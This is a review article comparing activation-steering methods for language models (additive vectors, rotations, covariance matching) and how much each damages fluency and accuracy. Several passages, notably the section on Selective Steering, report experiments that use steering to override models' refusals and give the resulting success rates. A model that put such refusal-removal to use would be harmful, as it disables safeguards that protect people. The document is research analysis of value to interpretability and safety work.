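# Do alternatives to adding a steering vector damage a language model's output less? The comparative evidence

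## How activation steering works and how it damages output

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves by editing the numbers it computes while generating text. A developer who wants a chatbot to flatter its users less could also use one of two older methods. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, and prompting changes the input text. Steering leaves both alone and intervenes partway through the computation. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) treat it as a third way of adapting a model, attractive partly because a developer can restore the original model just by stopping the edits.

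Researchers usually steer a model by finding a direction in its activations that corresponds to a behavior, then adding a multiple of that direction as the model runs. Adding too little has little effect, but adding too much makes the model repeat itself, stray from the question or state things that are false. Researchers have proposed several other edits that they hope will produce the same change in behavior with less damage.

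### Activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model often used in steering research, has 32 layers, and its vectors each contain 4,096 numbers.

Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward component, which works on each token separately. Both compute an update and add it to the vector:

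h(next layer) = h + attention update + feed-forward update

This running total is the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation, or hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Because each layer only adds to the activation, a vector injected halfway through the layers carries through to the output. Each component also rescales its input to a standard size before using it, a step called normalization. An activation's length, or norm, therefore matters mostly relative to the updates that later layers add, because an update of a given size moves a short activation much more than a long one.

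### Mean-difference addition

The standard recipe comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Their name for it shortens to CAA, and other papers call the same kind of edit DiffMean or DiM. Take sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The researchers wrote out a multiple-choice question twice, once ending in the letter of the sycophantic answer and once in the letter of the other answer. They ran both versions through the model and recorded the activation at that final letter, at one chosen layer. The two prompts differ in a single token, so most of what the activations encode about the question itself cancels when one subtracts them. Averaging over hundreds of such pairs removes more of the noise:

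v = (mean activation with the behavior) − (mean activation without it)

During generation, the researchers replace activations at the chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes away from the behavior. Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every position after the user's prompt, though other groups edit the prompt's tokens as well.

When a user told Llama 2 7B that people should eat only dessert and asked for its opinion, adding the sycophancy vector at layer 13 with a strength of 2 produced a reply calling this a great idea. With a strength of −2, the model declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar, calories and fat. Computing the vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor, which partly explains why mean-difference addition became the default.

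The method assumes that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. Ostermann and colleagues argue that approximate linear structure is enough, provided that adding a vector in that direction has predictable effects.

### Why the strength is hard to set

Suppose αv has length 8 and points at right angles to an activation of length 10. The sum has length √(10² + 8²), about 12.8, and points about 39 degrees away from the original direction. Adding the same vector to an activation of length 40 turns it by only about 11 degrees and lengthens it by 2 percent. The same steering strength can therefore change one activation much more than another. The addition also changes direction and length together. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) object that one number controls both changes, which may have quite different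 consequences.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) gives typical activation norms of about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and about 188 at layer 24. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 30 would turn the shorter activation by 22 degrees and the longer one by 9. Norms usually vary less within a layer. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports that, past the first few layers, their standard deviation was at most 8.5 percent of their mean in the four main models and at most 14.6 percent across all eight. Gemma models are an exception in Aparin and Gaintseva's measurements, with much more variation than Llama or Qwen at most layers. The problem therefore arises mainly when a steering strength chosen for one layer or model is used in another.

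Expressing strength as a fraction of the activation's norm makes settings easier to compare, but it doesn't give one strength that works for every prompt. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does this token by token, and Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, reports the size of each edit relative to the average norm at its layer. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward talking about the Eiffel Tower, using a direction from a sparse autoencoder (a separate network that breaks activations into interpretable features) instead of a difference of means. On the prompt "Who are you?", a strength of 8 worked well and 11 produced gibberish. On a request for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect and 11 worked.

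*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) theoretically analyzes mean-difference addition in an idealized model that has learned its training data perfectly. As the steering strength α grows, the probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve and levels off. The paper measures damage by cross-entropy, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the true next token. A perfectly trained model already has the minimum cross-entropy, so steering raises it. Near α = 0, the increase is roughly proportional to α², so doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the damage.

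They also proved that at extreme strengths a real transformer's output stops depending on the prompt, because αv becomes much larger than h and normalization shrinks their sum back to a standard size, leaving almost nothing of h. In their experiments on eleven language models, the curves mostly had the predicted shapes. The idealized model treats each concept as its own separate set of words, so it predicts the shape of the curves better than the strength at which a particular language model breaks. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) found a similar pattern when steering away from toxicity and toward fear or sadness, with the effect leveling off while perplexity and repetition rose sharply.

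### What damaged output looks like

The early signs of damage are easy to miss because the text still reads well. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered thirteen models as they summarized articles and found that the first sign was invented facts. One article described criticism of the airline Finnair on social media over its flights through Ukrainian airspace. The unsteered summary included the criticism, but at a steering strength of 1.5, the summary said Finnair had been praised for reassuring its passengers.

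To see how common this was, they had people check 25 summaries per setting for contradictions with the source. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the count rose from 4 without steering to 10 when they steered sentiment one way and 9 when they steered it the other. In the 8-billion-parameter version, it rose from 1 to 3 and 4, respectively. The samples are small, but the results fit the wider finding that steering damaged larger models' output less.

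At higher strengths, steering can make the output degenerate into repetition. Steering a small Llama model along a toxicity direction produced long runs of "and and and" at one extreme and a single repeated obscenity at the other. In *Model vs. User* (2026), a repetition score for one Qwen condition rose from 0.09 without steering to 0.74 under CAA. This can happen even when steering achieves its purpose. When *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) steered models from English into Chinese, strong edits in later layers made the output repetitive even while it stayed in Chinese.

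Steering can also cause wrong answers on tasks unrelated to the target behavior. Raj chose strengths for CAA that kept losses on three multiple-choice benchmarks within three points, then tested the same settings on other tasks. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell by 10.24 percentage points on average. But each condition used only 64 questions, so the individual results are very uncertain, and only 14 of the 56 conditions showed a clear drop on their own. In Raj's open-ended tests, a few answers were still unfinished at the 4,096-token limit.

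### How researchers measure the damage

Perplexity is the most common measure. It is the exponential of the cross-entropy:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log P(token t | the tokens before it) )

where T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the scoring model was about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Researchers use this number in two ways that are easy to confuse. They may measure the perplexity of generated text, where another model scores what the steered model writes. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses the unsteered version of the same model as the scorer. Researchers may also measure perplexity on fixed reference text, where the steered model scores passages that people wrote. Aparin and Gaintseva used 200 passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia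 articles, and divided the steered model's perplexity by the unsteered model's perplexity on the same passages.

Lower perplexity means more predictable text, and repetitive text is very predictable. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), stronger steering cut the perplexity of one Gemma model's output from 60.5 to 19.6 because the text had collapsed into repetition, such as "contentment contentment". In the same experiments, a Qwen model's output became incoherent instead, and its perplexity rose above 2,400.

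Diversity measures detect loops more directly. The simplest is the number of different words divided by the total. Distinct-2 does the same for two-word sequences, so "and and and and" scores 0.33 because it contains three pairs but only one distinct pair. Some groups also use detectors that flag a word repeated back to back. Each method can miss repetition that the other detects. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), one setting kept 95 percent of normal word diversity, although a detector flagged 30.6 percent of its outputs as degenerate. Another setting fell to 35 percent of normal diversity and its outputs repeated whole phrases, but the detector flagged none of them.

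Researchers usually test for lost knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They count a drop in the share of correct answers after steering as a side effect. Panickssery and colleagues used MMLU questions too, but measured the average probability of the correct answer on ten questions per subject, and found no significant effect from CAA. But MMLU only requires the model to choose an option, so it can miss damage to longer answers. Raj's endless answers came from settings he had chosen partly to protect MMLU accuracy.

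The last common measure uses another language model to grade the output. The grader separately rates each response 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the target concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. Louapre combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept scores zero, as does on-topic gibberish. At his best steering strength for a single Eiffel Tower feature, responses averaged only about 0.75 for concept, 1.5 for relevance and 1.0 for fluency.

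### Which edit costs least?

The alternatives to adding a steering vector fall into four families. Rotation steering, used in *Angular Steering* (2025), turns an activation toward a target direction, usually while keeping its norm. Affine matching rescales and shifts activations so that their mean and spread match those of a target set. Transport steering maps the source distribution of activations onto the target distribution while moving the activations as little as possible overall. Capping changes an activation only when its component along a direction passes a set limit.

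Any of these edits is harmless if it is weak enough, so a method that leaves fluency intact may simply have steered the model less. Finding out which method damages output least requires a matched-effect comparison, in which researchers tune each method to the same target effect, meaning the same amount of intended change in behavior, and then compare the side effects.

Researchers can't match steering methods by their strength settings. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* explains that additive methods have a multiplier, Angular Steering has an angle, and a transport method may have a weight that blends the original activation with the moved one. There is no standard way to convert an angle into a multiplier, so researchers have to match on something they can measure after the edit. Aparin and Gaintseva matched on how closely the edited activations align with the concept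 direction, which is much easier to control than behavior but isn't equivalent to it.

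## The case for rotating activations

Adding a steering vector changes an activation's length as well as its direction. Supporters of rotation think the change in direction steers the model, while the change in length risks damaging the output for no benefit, so they rotate the activation and keep its length the same.

### Why length might matter

If models encode concepts as directions, the meaning of an activation depends on where it points. *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (Pham and Nguyen, 2024) argues that length only reflects how intense that meaning is. Pham and Nguyen measured activations in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found that those at the same layer had roughly the same length, whether they came from true or false answers. They think an edit should preserve this consistency. *Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama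 3.1 8B, where average lengths for correct and incorrect answers differed by less than 1 percent at all 32 layers.

These measurements suggest that length carries little information about whether an answer is true. They don't show that changing it does harm. For that, supporters of rotation usually point to normalization. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models apply a step called RMSNorm before each attention and feed-forward component:

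RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d)

Here d is the number of entries in the activation, g is a list of learned scales, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Doubling h also doubles RMS(h), so the result stays the same. *Angular Steering* concludes that direction matters to the model and magnitude mostly doesn't, and its poster therefore states, "Interventions should be norm-preserving."

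But this argument also weakens the case for rotation. If the next component's output doesn't depend on an activation's length, lengthening the activation can't hurt that component. Any harm from the added length has to come through the residual stream, where later updates have less effect when added to a longer activation.

*Angular Steering* also includes a derivation showing how similar the two edits are. Split an activation into its component along a unit target direction u and a perpendicular remainder, h = (h·u)u + r. Adding αu changes only the first part, so the new angle from u satisfies

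tan(angle) = |r| / (h·u + α)

Rotating an activation h in the plane of h and u can turn it by the same angle as adding a vector. In the earlier example, adding a vector of length 8 turned an activation of length 10 by 39 degrees and lengthened it to 12.8. A rotation by 39 degrees gives the same direction but keeps the length at 10. To do this, it shrinks the component along the original activation to 7.8, which addition would have left at 10. For a single activation, the two results differ only by a scaling factor of 1.28, so the case for rotation depends on that factor doing damage. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this by varying angle and length separately.

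Rotation could still be easier to tune even if changing an activation's length is harmless. The strength of an added vector has to be set to suit the activation norms at its layer, whereas an angle means the same thing at every layer and can't exceed a full turn. A rotation can also bring activations to the same angle regardless of their length.

### Reflecting activations and adjusting the angle

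Pham and Nguyen wanted to move activations from a region associated with false answers to one associated with true answers. Computing a full rotation matrix for every activation would be slow, so they approximated the rotation with a reflection and a learned angle.

They first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates activations from correct and incorrect answers. Its weights, w, define a flat boundary through the origin. When an activation a falls on the incorrect side, the method reflects it across the boundary:

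a_r = a − 2 (w·a / w·w) w

This reverses the component along w and leaves everything else alone, so the length doesn't change. A small neural network then predicts γ, the angle between a and the activation it ought to become. If φ is the angle between a and its reflection, the final activation is

a′ = [sin(γ) a_r + sin(φ − γ) a] / sin(φ)

Rotating by γ = 0 returns the original activation, and rotating by γ = φ returns its reflection. The method does not change activations that the probe places on the correct side. Pham and Nguyen edited the five layers with the most accurate probes.

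Their main test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. On the version where a model picks the one correct answer, accuracy rose from 29.6 to 51.8 percent in Llama 2 7B and from 36.4 to 52.3 percent in Llama 3 8B. In Mistral 7B it rose from 54.3 to 55.0 percent, well within the standard error of about 2.5 points.

The additive baseline was Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which adds a mean-difference vector to the outputs of selected attention heads. ITI reached 33.7 percent in Llama 2 and 39.9 percent in Llama 3. Pham and Nguyen used a strength of 15, as the original ITI paper recommended, and also tried 50 and 200 for comparison. In Llama 2, ITI at a strength of 200 changed 14 percent of answers from wrong to right but 20 percent from right to wrong. Householder Pseudo-Rotation changed 29 percent from wrong to right and 7 percent from right to wrong.

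Householder Pseudo-Rotation also seemed to have almost no effect on fluency. On Wikipedia text from WikiText-2, Llama 3's perplexity was 11.95 without steering and 11.96 with the method. ITI raised it to 17.05 at a strength of 15 and to more than 4,300 at a strength of 50. The two methods don't need to be matched on target effect here, because Householder Pseudo-Rotation had both a larger target effect and smaller side effects, so it clearly did better on these tests.

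It's less clear that rotation was the reason. ITI adds its vector regardless of the activation, whereas Householder Pseudo-Rotation edits an activation only when the probe classifies it as incorrect. Pham and Nguyen don't report how often this happened on Wikipedia text. If edits were rare, perplexity would have barely changed whatever kind of edit the method made. The gap between the methods was also much smaller when the models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA questions. In Llama 2, 42.3 percent of answers were closer to a true reference than to a false one with Householder Pseudo-Rotation, compared with 41.6 percent with ITI, a difference of about three questions. In Llama 3, the figures were 44.7 and 41.3 percent.

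Without the angle network, the method only reflected activations across the boundary. Accuracy was then 30.1, 35.9 and 53.8 percent in the three models, about the same as with no steering. Moving activations to the "correct" side while preserving their length therefore did not noticeably improve accuracy without a well-chosen angle.

The other comparison is a closer test of rotation against addition. Pham and Nguyen trained a network to predict a separate vector to add to each activation, so addition could adapt to each activation as rotation does. This method scored 33.7 percent in Llama 2 and did worse than no steering in the other two models. The result favors rotation, but the additive network may have learned its task badly, because predicting thousands of numbers is much harder than predicting one angle.

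Householder Pseudo-Rotation also raised scores on multiple-choice tests of bias, ethics and toxicity in all three models, but these tests included no additive baseline for comparison. The most striking gain, from 21.7 to 60.9 percent on ethical questions in Llama 2, was a rise from 5 to 14 correct answers out of 23.

### Rotating within a fixed plane

Angular Steering, proposed by Vu and Nguyen, needs no trained networks. It computes a mean-difference direction at two points in each layer and uses the one most similar to the others on average as the first axis of a plane, b₁. The second axis, b₂, is the main way these directions vary across layers, after removing any overlap with b₁.

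Let p be the part of an activation that lies in this plane. The method replaces it with a vector of the same length at a chosen angle θ:

h′ = h − p + |p| (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

Suppose a toy activation is (3, 4, 12) and its first two coordinates form the plane of rotation. The part in the plane is (3, 4), which has length 5. Rotating that part to 0 degrees changes the activation to (5, 0, 12), and rotating it to 90 degrees changes the activation to (0, 5, 12). The third coordinate stays at 12. In a real model, thousands of coordinates lie outside the plane, so the rotation leaves most of the activation unchanged.

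An adaptive version applies the formula only to activations with a positive component along b₁. Vu and Nguyen apply it just after every normalization step, so it changes the input to each attention or feed-forward component without directly overwriting the residual stream. It slowed generation by less than 4 percent.

Vu and Nguyen tested rotation mainly on refusal, in six Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They tuned both rotation and addition for the comparison, and *Angular Steering* reports identical scores for the two methods in each of the six models on its main measure of success. On a second measure, rotation was ahead in two models by one or two prompts out of 104. We would expect a tie from the derivation, because both methods worked in the plane of the activation and the target direction for this test, where they can reach the same directions. The advantage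 Vu and Nguyen claim for rotation here is convenience, since they tuned one angle for it but a separate strength at each layer for addition.

The paper has no equivalent fluency comparison with tuned addition. Instead, it compares rotation in the fixed plane with rotation in the plane of the activation and the target direction, which it associates with earlier additive methods. It rotates the activations through a full circle in 10-degree steps and uses the unsteered model to measure the perplexity of the text generated at each angle. For Qwen 2.5 7B, unsteered text had a perplexity of 2.6, and the highest value at any angle was 2.7 in the fixed plane and 33.5 in the other. For Gemma 2 9B, the corresponding figures were 2.2, 2.3 and 35.1.

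How much of the activation each rotation moves explains this gap better than length, which both rotations preserve. Every activation lies entirely within the plane that it forms with the target direction, so a large rotation in that plane can reverse nearly all of its content. Addition can't do this at any strength, because it leaves the part of the activation perpendicular to the target direction pointing the same way. Some of the worst results therefore come from angles that no additive edit could produce, so they are weak evidence about addition.

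The adaptive version mostly preserved the models' general abilities. Vu and Nguyen tested them on tinyBenchmarks, which contains 100 questions from each of several standard tests, and found accuracy close to the unsteered level at most angles. The exception was Qwen 2.5 3B, which lost accuracy on every test over about a third of the range of angles. On math problems, it often got the right answer but didn't put it in the expected format.

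Without the adaptive rule, the models with 7 billion parameters or more still wrote coherent text at every rotation angle, but both 3-billion-parameter models often produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles. Given English prompts, the 3B Llama model scattered refusal phrases in various languages through its output, and the 3B Qwen model did so mainly in Chinese. The choice of plane also mattered. When the researchers rotated activations within a random plane, five of the six models showed little or no change in refusal, while Qwen 2.5 3B behaved erratically and often produced irrelevant or incoherent text.

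*Angular Steering* also reports smooth control of emotion, with a classifier's happiness score for the output rising gradually as the angle increased from 0 to 140 degrees. When asked how it was feeling, the model replied that it was "just numb" at one angle and "absolutely fabulous" at another. These experiments had no additive baseline either.

### Taking the shortest arc

Spherical Steering drops the fixed plane. It treats each activation as a point on a sphere and moves it along the shortest path toward the target direction, in the way that an aircraft follows a great circle. The conference summary of *Spherical Steering* compares this to turning a compass needle without changing its length. The target direction μ is an ordinary mean difference scaled to length 1. If θ is the angle between h and μ, and ĥ is h scaled to length 1, then

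h′ = |h| · [ sin((1 − t)θ) · ĥ + sin(tθ) · μ ] / sin θ

The number t sets how far along the path the activation moves. At t = 0 nothing changes. At t = 1 the activation keeps its length but points exactly along μ, so everything else it encoded is lost.

A gate sets t for each token. It measures s, the cosine of the angle between h and μ, and computes δ = −tanh(κs), which approaches 1 for activations pointing away from the target and −1 for those pointing toward it. Below a threshold β, t is zero. Above it,

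t = α (δ − β) / (1 − β)

where α sets the overall strength. With κ = 20, β = 0.3 and α = 0.8, an activation with a cosine of −0.05 turns by about 49 degrees. One with a cosine of +0.05 doesn't turn at all. Both are almost perpendicular to the target, so the gate can treat quite similar activations very differently.

In their experiments, You and colleagues used stronger additive baselines than the earlier work on rotation. They compared Spherical Steering with ITI, CAA and a method that rescales attention heads, tuning each separately and using the same data splits for all. On TruthfulQA, they averaged three multiple-choice scores. They also had two judge models rate written answers for truthfulness and informativeness, then multiplied the two percentages for a combined score. They instructed the model to reply "I have no comment", a truthful but uninformative answer, unless it was certain.

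| Model | Edit | Multiple choice | Truthful | Informative | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | None | 38.2 | 82.3 | 58.6 | 48.2 |
| | CAA | 40.5 | 84.6 | 58.7 | 49.7 |
| | Spherical | 53.2 | 82.1 | 66.6 | 54.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | None | 39.2 | 83.7 | 88.9 | 74.4 |
| | CAA | 43.2 | 99.0 | 68.6 | 68.0 |
| | Spherical | 51.6 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | None | 32.1 | 37.9 | 95.8 | 36.2 |
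| | CAA | 33.9 | 40.1 | 97.2 | 39.0 |
| | Spherical | 41.5 | 75.4 | 71.6 | 54.0 |

Spherical Steering has the best multiple-choice and combined scores in all three models. But in the Llama chat model, it raised the multiple-choice score by 15 points without making written answers more truthful. The combined score improved because the answers became more informative.

The table also shows that the two methods changed truthfulness by very different amounts. In Qwen, CAA made nearly every written answer truthful but lost 20 points of informativeness, while Spherical Steering raised truthfulness much less and lost almost no informativeness. In the base Llama model, Spherical Steering doubled truthfulness but lost 24 points of informativeness, while CAA hardly changed either. These results fall at different points on the trade-off between truthfulness and informativeness, so the combined score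 ranks the methods but can't show which would lose less informativeness at the same level of truthfulness.

You et al. also report results on five other multiple-choice benchmarks. Spherical Steering beat the best alternative by 11 points on COPA, which tests cause and effect, and by 10 points on StoryCloze, which asks for the sensible ending to a story. On the other three, including MMLU, it led by less than 1.5 points. They built and tuned the edit on a set-aside part of each benchmark, so these results are mostly further tests of the target effect. They don't show whether steering for truthfulness harms a model's other knowledge.

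Strong rotation badly damaged the output even with the gate in place. In the base Llama model, raising α from 0.4 to 1.0 at one layer increased the truthfulness of written answers from 49 to 97 percent, but informativeness fell from 97 to 12 percent. The combined score peaked at 54 and then dropped to 11, below the unsteered model's 36. All of these edits preserved the activation's length exactly, so preserving length doesn't guarantee useful output. We can't tell from this sweep whether letting the length change would have done more damage.

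To see what the gate contributes, You and colleagues removed it and applied the same rotation to every token in Qwen 2.5 7B. Rotation alone still beat the additive baselines on multiple choice. For written answers, the combined score fell sharply once α passed 0.6, whereas with the gate it stayed stable up to 1.0. Rotation seems to account for much of the multiple-choice gain, and the gate for much of the protection at high strengths.

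The best evidence for rotation comes from another ungated experiment, in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. You et al. applied rotation and CAA at the same layer, at ten strengths each, and measured the loss of effective rank, which is roughly how many independent directions the activations still use. Where both methods had lost about 50, rotation was 8 to 10 points more accurate on multiple choice. Rotation's combined score for written answers also improved over a wide range of strengths, while CAA's stayed flat or fell. Comparing the methods at equal rank loss controls for the amount of disturbance much better than comparing each at its own best setting. However, effective rank is a geometric measure of the activations, and it matters to readers of the output only insofar as losing it predicts worse text.

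The number of edited layers had an even larger effect. Rotating at three layers of the Llama chat model instead of one raised the combined score from 52 to 74, mostly by making answers more informative. Using four or five layers lowered it again. Spherical Steering beat CAA, the best additive baseline in that model, by only 5 points. Differences of that size could easily come from how thoroughly each group searched for the best layers to edit.

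### Does Angular Steering change activation length?

Dang and Ngo (*Selective Steering*, 2026) offer a different explanation for the incoherent text that Angular Steering produces in small models. They claim that the method's formula doesn't actually preserve the length of activations, and that this distorts them more with each layer.

Their proof sets θ to zero, where one might expect the formula to do nothing. At that angle it becomes

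h′ = h − p + |p| b₁

This equals h only when p already points along b₁. For any other activation, h′ differs from h, and Dang and Ngo conclude that their lengths must differ too.

That last step is wrong, because two different vectors can have the same length. In the toy example, the formula changes (3, 4, 12) to (5, 0, 12), and both have length 13. The same holds in general. The formula removes p, which leaves a remainder perpendicular to the plane, and then adds back a vector in the plane with the same length as p. By Pythagoras,

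|h′|² = |h − p|² + |p|² = |h|²

So Angular Steering's formula does preserve length, at zero degrees and at every other angle.

The proof does pick up on a real difference, which is that Angular Steering turns activations *to* an angle and Selective Steering turns them *by* an angle. Selective Steering uses the rotation matrix

R = I − (b₁b₁ᵀ + b₂b₂ᵀ) + [b₁ b₂] R_θ [b₁ b₂]ᵀ

where I leaves a vector unchanged and R_θ is the usual two-dimensional rotation. At zero degrees this does nothing. At 90 degrees it changes (3, 4, 12) to (−4, 3, 12), while Angular Steering gives (0, 5, 12). Turning every activation to the same angle erases differences in where they pointed within the plane, and turning them all by the same angle keeps those differences. This could plausibly affect coherence, but it has nothing to do with length.

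It also undermines an experiment that Dang and Ngo present as evidence for preserving norm. They used both formulas to override refusals in three models, at the same layers and with the same value of θ. Their own formula succeeded on 68 to 85 percent of prompts, and Angular Steering's on no more than 3 percent. But they had chosen the value to suit their own formula, and θ means something different in Angular Steering's. With Angular Steering's formula, the models still refused about 98 percent of the time, which suggests that the edit pointed activations in the wrong direction rather than breaking the models.

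### Rotating only at some layers

The more useful part of Selective Steering is its rule for choosing layers. Dang and Ngo average the activations for each of two contrasting sets of prompts and measure each average's component along the target direction. They rotate only at layers where one component is positive and the other is negative. In early layers the activations for the two sets overlap, so the model hasn't yet separated the concept, and a rotation there may only disturb other information.

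The tests covered eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, again on refusal. Selective Steering kept perplexity below the paper's threshold for instability at every angle in all eight models, while both versions of Angular Steering often exceeded it, especially in the smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, the share of repeated four-word sequences, averaged across angles, was 82 percent for standard Angular Steering, 42 percent for the adaptive version and 2 percent for Selective Steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, Selective Steering produced slightly more repetition than either version of Angular Steering.

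Selective Steering also preserved general abilities well, even at the angle where each method had its largest effect on refusal. On 100 grade-school math problems, the unsteered Gemma 2 2B scored 70 percent, Selective Steering 69 percent and adaptive Angular Steering 8 percent. On Qwen 2.5 7B, both methods succeeded on 87.5 percent of refusal prompts, so their side effects can be compared at equal effectiveness. Selective Steering kept TruthfulQA accuracy at its unsteered level of 63 percent, while the adaptive version lowered it to 47 percent. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, Selective Steering scored 59 percent and the adaptive version 45 percent. The adaptive version did 3 or 4 points better on two other tests, a small difference with only 100 questions in each.

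Both methods preserve length, so these results can't show that rotation beats addition. The paper's additive baseline is also weak evidence. Dang and Ngo don't state its strength, and its refusal results match those of standard Angular Steering to four decimal places in all eight models and on all four measures. Two independently tuned edits would be very unlikely to agree that closely. In both Gemma models, the strength was clearly too high, because addition scored between 0 and 1 percent on every general benchmark and nearly all of its output was repetition.

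Dang and Ngo's ablation of the layer rule is more informative. They kept the rotation matrix and angle fixed and varied the layers at which they rotated activations in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B. Rotating at the layers the rule selects succeeded on 74, 85 and 68 percent of prompts, respectively. Rotating at every layer succeeded on 31, 55 and 28 percent, and rotating at a random half of the layers succeeded on at most 2 percent. They picked the angle that worked best for the rule's layers, which probably exaggerates the gap, but rotation without the rule was clearly much less successful at that angle.

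Rotating at every layer also exposed a problem with measuring the target effect. For the smallest Qwen model, one safety classifier labeled 98 percent of the outputs harmful, while another labeled 31 percent harmful. Dang and Ngo read the outputs and found that the first classifier was flagging repetitive and incoherent answers as unsafe, so it counted damaged outputs as successful steering.

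## The case for matching the target distribution

Rotation keeps each activation's length fixed, but adding a vector can also get the spread of activations wrong. A model's activations for polite text, for example, have an average and vary around it in a particular way. Mean-difference addition moves the average of the source activations to the target average but leaves their variation unchanged. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, argue that a constant shift can therefore push activations outside the distribution the model saw in training, which may weaken the steering and harm general performance. A map that carries the whole source distribution onto the target distribution should avoid this, because the steered activations would resemble ones the model produces without steering.

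### What a constant shift leaves out

Consider one coordinate of an activation. Suppose its values have a mean of 2 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1 in the source examples, and a mean of 5 and a spread of 2 in the target examples. Mean-difference addition adds 3 to every value. Affine matching instead uses

x′ = 5 + 2(x − 2)

A value of 4, which is two standard deviations above the mean of the source examples, becomes 7 under the shift and 9 under the affine map. In the target examples, 9 is also two standard deviations above the mean, but 7 is only one. The shift gives the values the target mean but only half the target standard deviation.

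Those shifted values are still typical of the target, but they cluster too closely around its mean. The shift works less well if we swap the source and the target. It then subtracts 3, so a value of 9 becomes 6, which is four standard deviations above the new target mean. The affine map sends 9 to 4, which is only two standard deviations above it. Ignoring spread is therefore risky mainly when the source is wider than the target. Rodríguez and colleagues say the source is usually narrower than the target when the aim is to suppress a behavior, which is the safer case for a shift.

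Stretching can push activations too far. In the original example, a value of 5 is already typical of the target, but the shift moves it to 8 and the affine map moves it to 11, three standard deviations above the target mean. An affine map produces the target distribution only if its inputs come from the source distribution, so it needs a good rule for which activations to edit.

A shift also leaves the correlations between coordinates unchanged. Suppose two coordinates rise and fall together in the target examples but vary independently in the source. After a shift they still vary independently, so some steered activations have one high value and one low value, a combination that is rare in the target. Stretching each coordinate separately doesn't change the correlation either, so correcting it takes a map that mixes coordinates.

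Even a perfect match wouldn't guarantee good output. An edit could reproduce the target distribution exactly by giving each prompt the activation of some unrelated target prompt, and the model would then answer the wrong question. Transport steering limits this problem by moving activations as little as possible overall, usually measured by squared distance.

### Matching the mean and covariance

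Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, worked out which affine edits move activations least. They first required only that the steered source activations have the same mean as the target activations. The affine edit that does this with the least movement adds the mean difference with a strength of 1.

They then required the covariance to match as well. Covariance is a table recording how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. If μ_s and Σ_s are the source mean and covariance, and μ_t and Σ_t are those of the target, the solution is

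h′ = μ_t + W(h − μ_s)

W = Σ_s^(−1/2) (Σ_s^(1/2) Σ_t Σ_s^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_s^(−1/2)

where a power of 1/2 means a matrix square root. With a single coordinate, W is the target spread divided by the source spread, which is the 2 in the earlier example. If the source and target have the same covariance, W leaves activations unchanged and the edit is a plain shift again. Other matrices would also produce the target covariance, but this one does so with the least movement.

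Singh and colleagues call this edit MiMiC, short for Minimally Modified Counterfactuals. The same formula gives the optimal transport map between two Gaussian distributions (multidimensional bell curves), because a Gaussian is fully described by its mean and covariance. For other distributions, MiMiC matches the mean and covariance but not necessarily anything else.

They tested both edits on toxicity in GPT-2 large, an older and smaller model than most in this field. They fitted the edits to comments that people had labeled toxic or non-toxic, then edited the model's last hidden state at each step of generation, but only when that state was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. They generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 prompts, scored their toxicity with an automated classifier, and measured their perplexity with the larger GPT-2 XL.

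| Edit | Average score of the most toxic continuation | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.7 |
| Mean matching | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.0 |
| Mean and covariance matching | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 |

Matching covariance reduced toxicity further but also raised perplexity further. Mean matching lowered the toxicity probability by 9 points and raised perplexity by 3.3, while MiMiC lowered it by 16 points and raised perplexity by 6.0. With both edits, perplexity therefore rose by just under 0.4 for each point of toxicity reduction. Word diversity stayed the same with mean matching and fell slightly with MiMiC, from 0.58 to 0.54.

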